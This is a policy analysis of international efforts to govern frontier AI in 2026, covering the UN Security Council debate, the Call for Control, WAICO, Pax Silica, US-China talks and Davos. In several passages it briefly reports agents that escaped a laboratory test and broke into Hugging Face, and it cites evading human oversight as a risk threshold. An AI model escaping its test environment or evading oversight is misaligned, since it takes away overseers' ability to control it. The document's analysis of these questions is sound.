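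| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Fast and accurate reporting; secure channels for warning of new vulnerabilities | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; no building of systems without strong evidence that they can be kept safe |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Common tests; ways to verify commitments; narrow bans, such as on using AI to develop biological weapons |
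| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Measures such as mandatory sharing of agents' full traces | Wider use of open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries do not control it |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but they disagreed more about who should act first. Bengio told the Council that the race between companies "is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments would have to cooperate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

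The governments were further apart. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account, reports that he also said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. According to the same account, Russia held that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should set its own controls and any talks should be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", as quoted in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to accept public regulation and oversight.

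The United States and Russia both broadly reject international control over what a country builds. Russia's formula would also let any state block a text, and strictly intergovernmental talks could exclude the companies that own the models. China appears more open to global rules, but in this account its complaint is largely about who has access to AI. A government can support global governance to gain access and still refuse to admit inspectors. The United States and Russia would probably veto any limit on developing frontier models, so the Security Council won't impose one soon.

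Amodei's narrow ban has better prospects because the Council has done something similar before. In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to outlaw the making of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could add a duty to stop AI services from helping such groups, without restricting model development. Enforcement would still depend on each country's laws and police.

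The Council returned to AI on 24 November to discuss drones and the use of AI in war. Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Autonomous weapons and escaped agents are different problems, and the Council has only a few hours to spend on both.

### The Call for Control

Two days before the September meeting, a group of leaders published an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Trump rejected the next day. On 21 September 2026 it had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Aguirre counted 22 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Other leaders could still sign.

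The Call makes three requests:

- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation
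- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that can set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as rich democracies such as Germany, Canada and Australia. The request for expertise in every region reflects the priority governments had expressed in the consultation. But by 21 September no permanent member of the Security Council had signed, not even France, which was about to chair the meeting. The absentees therefore included the United States and China, which have most of the world's frontier developers.

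The Call's wording is also softer than its title. The phrase "explore creating" does not commit anyone to creating an institution. The Call also asks companies for mandatory testing, although only a government can make testing mandatory. But it does name the functions a new body would need, which the Geneva summary does not.

### Three models for a new institution

International agencies already do some of these jobs in other fields. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses evidence, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects. Each works because its field has a feature that AI lacks.

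The UN's scientific panel already resembles the IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988 to review published climate research. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. The AI panel skips that step, so it can publish every year, whereas the IPCC's last full assessment took more than seven years. In September the panel also issued a brief on the agents that broke into Hugging Face, about two months after the breach became public.

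Evidence about AI is less open than evidence about the climate. Researchers anywhere can check a claim about warming against temperature records and satellite data, but only a handful of companies hold the most important facts about frontier models, such as what an unreleased model can do or how often agents have escaped from tests. A panel with no right to see those companies' records can only summarise what they choose to release. An IPCC for AI would therefore need the kind of access that the Call requests for evaluators.

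ICAO has 193 member states, and its governing council of 36 adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A state that can't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Instead, other states can put pressure on a country that falls below the minimum by refusing to recognise its aircraft and pilot certificates.

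Countries can enforce aviation standards by refusing to let an aircraft land, but AI has no equivalent. A model reaches foreign users over the internet or as a download, and the agents that entered Hugging Face got there from a laboratory test. The EU can keep a product off its market, which comes closest, but most countries lack that leverage. Aviation standards also draw on decades of crash investigations, while AI evaluators have not yet agreed on how a test score relates to real harm.

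The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks states' records of their nuclear material against what its inspectors find, and it can report a breach to the Security Council. These checks work because a bomb needs a substance that inspectors can weigh. The agency estimates that someone could make one weapon from 8 kilograms of plutonium, or from highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

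AI has no material that can be monitored the way uranium can. Chips come closest, which is why verification proposals focus on them, but anyone who has a finished model can copy it. Any compute threshold will also go out of date, whereas the amount of highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb, about 25 kilograms, will be the same in ten years.

There is also a political difference, which may be harder to overcome. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, full inspections apply to the states that gave up nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the countries that are ahead in AI. The United States and China would need to accept full inspections from the outset, which the nuclear powers have never done, and either country could veto the Security Council's response if inspectors reported it.

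The remaining job in the Call is to convene states when a model crosses a threshold. This isn't the main work of any of these agencies, but it is the job closest to what the UN can already do. Article 99 of the Charter lets the Secretary-General bring to the Security Council any matter that may threaten international peace. For AI, governments would have to agree on a threshold and require someone to report when a model crosses it. The joint tests by government institutes could supply the measurements, and the scientific panel could advise on what they mean. A meeting would not be binding, but it would bring governments together before an accident. The United States says it objects to dialogue that turns into governance, so a duty to meet may be the most it would accept.

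## Agreements among selected states

Governments that cannot get the 193 UN members to agree on a strong text can choose their partners instead. A small group has fewer potential objectors and can leave out the states most likely to object. For some purposes the group can be very small, since the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

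The drawback is that states outside the group can ignore its rules, attract business by offering looser ones, or found a rival group. Since December 2025 the United States and China have each founded a group on AI, and neither has joined the other's.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits began with a short guest list and grew. None of their declarations is legally binding.

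| Summit | Signatories | Main commitment | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Identify and study the risks of frontier AI together | No government that attended |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risk | China, which attended |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Make AI inclusive, open and sustainable | The United States and the United Kingdom |
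| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90, including some international organisations | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills and trustworthy AI | No leading AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. In Seoul, where companies made their own safety commitments, ministers went further and wanted to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them. Their examples were helping to make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight. They planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but the statement from that summit contains no thresholds.

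France renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation, while Britain found the statement too vague on global governance and too weak on national security.

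The New Delhi summit focused on AI adoption, especially in poorer countries. The United States signed the summit's declaration in the same week that Michael Kratsios of the White House said there that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI. It could do both because the declaration committed it to very little.

Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled and the safety commitments weakened. The larger group is probably part of the reason, as at the UN. But the change of US administration in January 2025 probably mattered more, because the new administration would have disliked the Seoul thresholds regardless of the group's size.

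The summits' shift from safety to adoption had a reasonable motive, since a country without access to AI has little reason to attend a summit on its dangers. Some of the safety work continued after the theme changed. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, and the Seoul summit led to the network of government testing institutes. Both are still producing results, though few people now consult the summit declarations.

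Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, the same year as the UN's second Global Dialogue in New York. The host strongly influences the summit's theme, so Switzerland could put the thresholds back on the agenda.

### Pax Silica

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on the sidelines of its own summit, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). This brought it into a much more exclusive group, the US-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes the initiative's aim as setting a "political and material perimeter".

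*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories to Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026. Ten joined in June, including Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU also signed, hoping for more resilient chip supplies and new opportunities for European business.

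The Pax Silica declaration concerns who supplies AI hardware and does not address the safety of models. The June summit also produced a separate statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, signed by the United States and 34 other countries. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises this statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, took a similar position when India joined, presenting the initiative as a counter to efforts that may constrain technological progress, according to News On AIR's *US Secretary Jacob Helberg Calls Pax Silica Declaration Blueprint for Future Innovation* (2026). Pax Silica therefore leans against the kind of limits that safety campaigners want, but the statement is non-binding and does not stop signatories from passing strict laws.

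In November 2026 a smaller group of states adopted the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, counts nine governments. The better figure is ten, because *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) names them all: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The EU is not among them. The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

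Keeping stolen models and smuggled chips away from criminals and hostile governments improves safety only in a narrow sense. It reduces misuse but does not address the risk that a model escapes from a trustworthy member's laboratory.

The initiative has little money so far. In July the State Department invited bids for three grants of $1 million to $50 million each, at most $150 million in total, from funds Congress had originally provided for chips. Experts at the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought this small for the initiative's ambitions and complained that the initiative had no public roadmap. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) has since described a proposed $250 million fund and raised doubts about who would pay for it and monitor it.

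One of the first projects is a digital platform that records the origin of chips and other AI equipment and speeds trusted shipments through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Its purpose is commercial, but it could also matter for safety. Any cap on computing power would need a reliable record of where chips went after leaving the factory, and a customs platform used by two dozen governments would be a good place to start. It would not cover chips that China makes for itself.

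Belonging to the group can also be unpopular at home. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has taken a more formal approach. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed a treaty to establish it, with headquarters in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July.

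WAICO does not legally exist yet because its treaty takes effect only after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified the treaty on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by Xinhua said that China was the first to ratify it. He said the organisation had 38 founding members and described it as still being set up.

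A threshold of three allows an early start, but Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the treaty article by article, warns that WAICO could begin work as little more than a bilateral arrangement. Its governing Council tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. In an organisation of 38, the quorum would be 26, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. The power to take decisions gives WAICO an advantage, at least on paper, over the UN's Global Dialogue, which can't take any.

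It is less clear what the Council would make decisions about. The treaty covers only civilian AI. One of its four purposes is to address the risks of AI collectively, and its functions include aligning members' governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions that Magliveras lists involves testing models, reporting incidents or limiting what anyone builds. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, does not include safety among the three priorities it gives in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Those priorities are building members' capacity, matching suppliers with customers, and supporting the UN.

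Magliveras thinks WAICO might still produce binding rules, which would then influence UN discussions. That seems optimistic, because WAICO stresses national sovereignty and includes Russia, which told the Security Council in September that each state should set its own controls.

WAICO members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. WAICO may also earn money from projects and, if the Council approves, accept gifts from companies and individuals, provided the gifts don't distort its purposes. Because WAICO also plans to align technical standards, a large gift from an AI developer would raise the question of whether it met that condition.

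Some of the experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion called WAICO "more of an optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, which is fair on present evidence. They also said it had few African participants, but SESEC's list shows that 10 of the 29 original signatories were African, as were 13 of the 37 members by early August. No Western country had joined. The same experts observed that China has helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy, so WAICO may matter less to its members than those models do.

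### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The United States and China each lead one of these groups, but neither group can settle issues between the two countries. They have to do that directly, and in 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in two months.

Before a summit between Trump and Xi, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Their officials were more accommodating. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, but no agreement was published. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes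 the two governments' first AI dialogue under Trump, held while he was rejecting guardrails in public. Washington then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. Analysts interviewed in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that the countries share a risk, but expected competition to hinder cooperation.

The agreement reported from the second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, is harder to establish because it rests on a US official's later account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

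In September, Xi called for keeping AI under human control, a general aim that could cover civilian models as well. In November, Bessent described something more specific, having a human involved in military decisions, but this leaves open how much that person does. An officer who must approve 100 AI-selected targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, so they are involved but hardly in control. Bessent, as treasury secretary, also doesn't give orders to the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

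In an earlier agreement, reached in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The agreement was narrower than what Bessent described and also had no means of verification, but each government can hold the other to its published account, which it cannot do with remarks in a CNBC interview.

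The incident channel is probably the most useful result of the 2026 talks, though it still needs rules on what to report. Experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion suggested specific subjects for cooperation, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models or reporting AI risks in the financial system. Cooperation on these modest subjects would benefit both governments without slowing their laboratories.

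### Many groups or one

Some analysts welcome these overlapping groups. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a policy paper that draws on 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, recommends that countries cooperate one field at a time and build on practical results, without first agreeing on broad principles. Chatham House supports small coalitions of governments, companies and researchers, linked by the UN's "Dialogue of Dialogues".

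Small groups of states move faster. Pax Silica grew from 7 signatories to 24 in about six months, and WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty in a year. The UN took almost two years to get from its advisory body's report to the first meeting of the Global Dialogue. But the fast groups agreed on things that required little of their members. No group has yet agreed quickly on a limit that would restrict its own developers, so the speed may have come as much from the easy subject as from the small membership.

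Supporters also argue that different problems call for different members. This is true of much practical work. Tracking chips requires the countries that make and ship them, while a standard for detecting deepfakes requires the companies that run the platforms. The argument fails for loss of control, because the United States and China are both indispensable and they lead separate groups.

Another hope is that rules tested in a small group will spread to other countries, as happened with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. About two dozen governments signed it in September 1987, and every UN member has since joined, partly because the protocol restricted trade in the banned chemicals with outsiders and later paid poorer countries to replace them. Pax Silica has some similar leverage because its members lead in designing advanced chips and in building the machines that make them. That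 leverage is incomplete because Taiwan, which makes most of those chips, has only endorsed the group's principles in a separate statement. Pax Silica could offer easier access to chips in return for safety testing, but has not done so.

Finally, having several groups means that others can continue if one stalls. For example, the network of testing institutes kept publishing after thresholds lost prominence at the summits. But a group can replace another only if it does the same work. Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO tests models, so neither could replace the testing institutes.

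One objection is that a choice of groups lets states pick the weakest rules. Suppose a strict group requires safety tests that cost a member 10 and offers benefits, such as easier access to chips, worth 15. A lax rival requires nothing and offers benefits worth 8. A state that can join only one will choose the lax group, for a net benefit of 8 rather than 5. If it can join both, it will do the tests, because membership in both gives it a net benefit of 13.

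The charge holds mainly where membership is exclusive, and at present membership isn't entirely exclusive. Kazakhstan has signed the Pax Silica declaration, the WAICO treaty and the Call for Control. The inner circle looks more closed, since none of the ten San Francisco signatories was among WAICO's 37 members in August. If the United States began to treat WAICO membership as a security risk, more countries would have to choose between groups, and a strict group would then need to offer them much more than a lax one.

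Governments also have little to escape by choosing one major grouping over the other, because neither has a demanding safety rule yet. The strictest rule in force, the EU's, applies to any company that sells in Europe, whichever grouping its government has joined. A single organisation could also end up with weak rules. If it worked by consensus, the least willing member could set the rules for everyone, and the other governments would have no alternative forum.

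A split over technical standards is the more immediate danger. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. China is not in the network of testing institutes, and in July a Chinese government research academy launched its own international initiative to pool evaluation methods and benchmarks. If the two efforts measured agents differently, each government could prefer the test that suited its own companies.

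Chatham House hopes that the Dialogue of Dialogues can provide "translation keys" between such systems, but admits that a badly run version would add to the fragmentation and that the Dialogue can't bind either power. One speaker in the July discussion compared the UN's best role to conducting an orchestra. Such coordination is a sensible goal for tests and incident reports, because governments can compare methods without giving up their own. But a limit on frontier models would require Washington and Beijing to accept the same rule, and no group that includes both has drafted one.

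## What Davos can and cannot do

American and Chinese officials and the heads of the largest AI companies spend a few days each January in Davos, a small Swiss mountain resort, for the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. At the 2026 meeting, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for minimum international safety standards. But proposals that participants favour in Davos become standards only when somebody with authority adopts them elsewhere.

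### A foundation without member states

The economist Klaus Schwab founded the Forum in 1971 as a private, not-for-profit foundation in Geneva. No treaty created it, and it has no member states. In January 2015 it signed an agreement with Switzerland that the World Economic Forum (2015) said confirmed its role as the "International Institution for Public-Private Cooperation". The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015) describes the agreement more modestly. It says the Swiss government had recognised the Forum as an "other international body", and that the agreement confirmed its status as a foundation and made it easier to recruit staff.

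Companies provide much of the World Economic Forum's support. The Forum's *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) lists membership, partnership and registration fees among its income, along with donations, and the Forum had a record 973 partners that year. A company's annual fee typically starts at around $75,000 and rises to $758,000 for a "strategic partner", according to Fortune (2026), and a company that pays still needs an invitation to Davos. Swissinfo counted 120 strategic partners in 2024. Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, co-chairs the Forum's board with André Hoffmann of the drugmaker Roche.

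Nearly 3,000 people from more than 130 countries attended the Davos meeting of 19–23 January 2026, including over 60 heads of state and about 830 chief executives and company chairs. They did not vote, and there was no common text to sign. The World Economic Forum describes its role as "to facilitate shared understanding". A disclaimer in its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) states that the findings do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum, its members or its partners.

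Two governments could sign a binding treaty during the week at Davos, but the location would add nothing to its legal force.

### Convening power

The Forum can bring decision-makers together and shape what they discuss, but it has no authority to bind them. This convening power is self-reinforcing, because a minister goes to Davos largely to meet the other people who go, and so it can survive a good deal of trouble. In August 2025 the trustees received the results of a long inquiry centred on Schwab, and insiders thought the Forum's future might depend on the next meeting, according to Swissinfo's *The Davos set in decline*. The trustees announced that they had found no evidence of material wrongdoing by Schwab, and the next meeting drew a record number of political leaders.

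A large meeting also saves participants time. Sixty heads of state can form 1,770 pairs, and arranging official visits for even a few of them would take months.

Convening power can lead to results by four routes:

- putting a subject on the agenda of people who had not treated it as their business
- drafting model rules that governments, standards bodies or companies can copy
- launching coalitions that pool money or expertise
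- giving leaders a chance to talk privately

Many successful projects have held a launch in Davos, but this is weak evidence that Davos caused them. It is more useful to ask what the people behind a project still lacked when they arrived and whether they found it there.

### Kofi Annan's speech

On 31 January 1999 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, proposed a "global compact" to the business leaders in Davos. He asked their companies to respect human rights, labour standards and the environment wherever they operated. In return, he offered the UN's help and its support for open markets. Governments had already accepted these principles in UN declarations, but the UN had made little progress with companies. Its member states gave up on a code of conduct for multinationals in 1992, after about 15 years of negotiations.

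The Forum gave Annan an audience of chief executives that he otherwise lacked. Georg Kell, who helped write the speech and later ran the Global Compact, has recalled that nobody had planned an organisation to follow it. The UN decided to build one because of the response. The Compact opened in New York in July 2000 with a few dozen companies and now has more than 20,000. The same speech at UN headquarters would probably have reached far fewer chief executives, so this is fairly strong evidence that Davos can help set the agenda.

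The Compact requires much less of companies than the abandoned code might have. Joining is voluntary. Members must report on their progress every year, and the UN removes those that don't, but it does not inspect their conduct. The political scientists Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared American members with non-members and found that members did better on superficial measures and worse on costly ones. A similar compact on AI could get many companies to publish safety policies, but it would be much less likely to make any of them delay a profitable model.

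### Two vaccine coalitions

Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, also launched publicly in Davos, in January 2000. By then its founders had done most of the work. The Gates Foundation had pledged $750 million, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and the World Bank had joined, and Gavi's board had started meeting in 1999. The founders still wanted publicity and more donors, and Davos was a convenient place to seek both. Without it, they would almost certainly have launched Gavi somewhere else.

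The Forum played a bigger part in creating the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases that offer companies little profit. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people. A promising vaccine had existed for years, but no one had paid for the necessary trials. In 2015 three vaccine experts wrote in a medical journal proposing a global vaccine fund. Participants in Davos worked on the idea in January 2016, and CEPI started there a year later with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical charity.

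CEPI's founders, who included the Forum itself, needed several governments to share the cost and drug companies to make the vaccines. All of them were at Davos two years in a row, and their conversations there were probably more useful than the launch, although the idea and the money came from elsewhere.

Gavi's model does not transfer easily to limits on AI, because both coalitions spend money on something their members want, while a limit on AI requires members to give something up. If five donors each promise $100 million for vaccines and one drops out, the fund can still buy 80% of what it planned. But if five developers promise to withhold a dangerous capability and one drops out and sells it, the capability is on the market anyway, and the other four have lost sales for very little benefit.

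A Davos launch would suit the parts of AI safety that can be achieved with funding. One candidate is a fund for testing laboratories in countries that now have to accept other countries' test results without being able to check them. A few willing donors could set up the fund without anyone's permission.

### The AI Governance Alliance

The Forum's main attempt to draft rules for AI is the AI Governance Alliance, which it launched in June 2023 and has since renamed the AI Global Alliance. It has more than 600 members from over 500 organisations, according to the Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance*. According to the Technical University of Munich, the alliance began with three workstreams, on safe systems, responsible applications and regulation, and IBM and Accenture served as its "knowledge partners". Both companies sell AI services, so they were helping to write advice on governing their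 own business.

The Alliance released its first three papers during the January 2024 Davos meeting and called for stronger global collaboration, Pharmaceutical Technology reported. The paper on safety, the Presidio AI Framework, covers the life of a generative model (one that produces text, images or other content) from data collection to everyday use. It advises developers to add safeguards early, when faults are easier to fix.

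Later papers covered the regulation of generative AI (October 2024), AI agents (December 2024) and responsible innovation (September 2025). In November 2025 the Alliance published *AI Agents in Action*, on how to evaluate and govern agents. This was a good choice of subject because the testing institutes' guide still leaves agents out.

The Alliance's timeline lists published papers and meeting dates. It does not list any law that cites one of these papers, any standards committee that has built on one, or any company that has announced it follows one, as might be expected if the papers worked as model rules.

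The World Economic Forum does not report any law based on its AI papers in its account of its technology work for the year to June 2026. It would very likely have reported such a law, since in the same account it mentions that San Francisco put one of its city programmes into the city's Climate Action Plan.

The closest thing the Alliance has to official backing is praise from Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI. DT Next reported that he called his country's collaboration with the Alliance "instrumental" in making the benefits of AI widely accessible. He did not say that the Emirates had adopted any of the Alliance's rules.

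The papers may still have had some influence, since officials often borrow ideas without citing them and experts take ideas from one committee to the next. The Forum also has a council on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most mental tasks. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI Safety Institute. Either could take an idea from the council to people with more authority. But both already had official channels for their views, so it is hard to tell what the Forum adds.

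### Talks behind closed doors

The best recent example of private diplomacy in Davos concerned Greenland, not AI. In January 2026 President Trump was demanding the island, a self-governing part of Denmark, and threatening tariffs. On Wednesday morning Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, told a Davos audience that he was working on the problem "behind the scenes". Around midday Trump ruled out using force. By Thursday morning he and Rutte had announced a "framework deal" that averted the tariffs, according to *4 takeaways from Davos 2026* (Markovitz, Hall and Whiting, 2026).

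The article, written by three Forum employees, presents the episode as proof that dialogue works. Trump and Rutte could have reached a deal by telephone, but being in the same town probably helped them move so quickly, and it gave them a large audience for the announcement.

Such deals depend on leaders who can personally deliver what they promise. Trump could withdraw his own threat, but a promise to hold back frontier models would be harder to keep, because he would need the companies to comply and would want some way to check on China.

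Deals made in Davos can also fade. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey, whose countries had come close to war in 1987, met there in January 1988 and declared that they would avoid another such crisis, but the goodwill did not last long.

The right people also have to be there. China's most prominent speaker in 2026 was Vice-Premier He Lifeng, but the understandings on AI that the US and Chinese governments reported later that year came from meetings between Trump and Xi in Washington and Shenzhen. Officials may have discussed AI safety privately in January, but there is no public sign that they agreed on anything.

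### January 2026

The main public discussion of AI safety was "The Day After AGI", a conversation between Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis argued that AI will cross borders and affect everybody, so countries need some shared understanding on "things like minimum safety standards for deployment". He would also have preferred a slightly slower pace, which he said would require coordination. He considered the technical problem of making AI safe very tractable if researchers had enough time and were not racing each other.

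Hassabis did not say what the minimum should be, who would test for it or what would happen to a company that fell short. A standard that applied only to "deployment" might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began in a laboratory test.

Amodei also wanted more time. He thought AI might surpass people at everything within a year or two, while Hassabis thought it might take five to ten. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, suggested that they could simply slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to reach.

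His alternative was to stop selling advanced chips to China. The race would then be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out". That confidence seems misplaced. OpenAI and Meta were also in the race, and neither was on the stage. A private deal to hold back products could also break competition law, and the plan works only if chip controls keep China far enough behind for long enough.

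The historian Yuval Noah Harari said that nobody has experience of building a society of humans and AI systems, so people need a self-correcting mechanism in case they choose badly. That is a good reason for anyone drafting an agreement to write rules that governments can revise, though a developer could not test a model against his advice.

Government speakers had other priorities. According to *Geopolitics took centre stage at Davos 2026* (Kastner, Schive and Balestrin, 2026), Trump's speech dealt with AI mainly as competition with China. Saudi Arabia's investment minister, Khalid Al-Falih, wanted AI to spread to every economy, and Roxana Mînzatu of the European Commission asked how workplaces could stay human-centred. Diplo's outside summary, *Davos 2026 reveals competing visions for AI* (2026), attributes the call for shared international safety standards only to Hassabis.

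On the available record, the people asking for safety rules were company heads, who can't legislate, while the politicians mostly talked about rivalry, access and jobs. Summaries leave out most of a week's discussions, so a minister may well have supported such rules in a smaller session.

More than 100 members of the Forum's advisory councils took part in 67 sessions, and participants called for clear frameworks with firm guardrails, according to *Where systems are straining, progress is still possible* (Loss, 2026). Their reasons were partly commercial, since they worried that differing rules on data, privacy and technical standards would slow the adoption of AI.

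The World Economic Forum's *How Davos dialogue delivers* (2026) gives examples of the Forum's results in five areas: cooperation against forced labour, networks of cities, job training, AI and water. None of these results is a safety standard. The AI example is a programme that recognises useful applications and has grown to cover 33 organisations in more than 30 countries. One of them, the Chinese company Ant Group, reported 90% diagnostic accuracy for a medical system. The Forum also launched five technology centres at the Davos meeting, two in the United Arab Emirates and one each in France, India and the United Kingdom.

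### Shared themes and actual influence

Several texts from later in 2026 resemble what people said in Davos, but this shows only that they share a theme. Showing that Davos influenced them would require evidence such as a text that cites the meeting, a participant who says they changed their mind there, or a detail that first appeared there.

Hassabis's views show why the distinction matters. Around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, he said that rules for AI have "to be international", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He already held this view when he brought it to Davos eleven months later.

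In July 2026 Demis Hassabis published a much more detailed plan. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under the US securities regulator's supervision. At first, frontier developers would voluntarily give the body access to their models up to 30 days before release. It would test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. Semafor reported that the developers could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

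This fills in much of what was missing in January. Hassabis hoped the scheme would be a starting point for international standards, but it begins with one country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that it is unclear why China would follow an American body. The 30-day period matches the one in the executive order Trump had signed in June. The order is a likelier source for it than anything said in Davos, though the match doesn't prove Hassabis took it from there.

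Other texts also have likelier sources:

| Theme in Davos | Later text | Likelier source |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety standards | Paris declaration, November | The Seoul commitments of 2024, which it cites |
| A slower pace | Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | The Hugging Face breach, which it discusses |
| Recovering from mistakes | Call for Control, September | Unknown, but it appeared two days before the Security Council met on loss of control |

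The Call for Control may be the best candidate for a link with Davos, because Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, attended the forum in January and helped lead the Call in September. However, the remarks that Kastner and colleagues quote from him are about the changing world order and do not mention AI.

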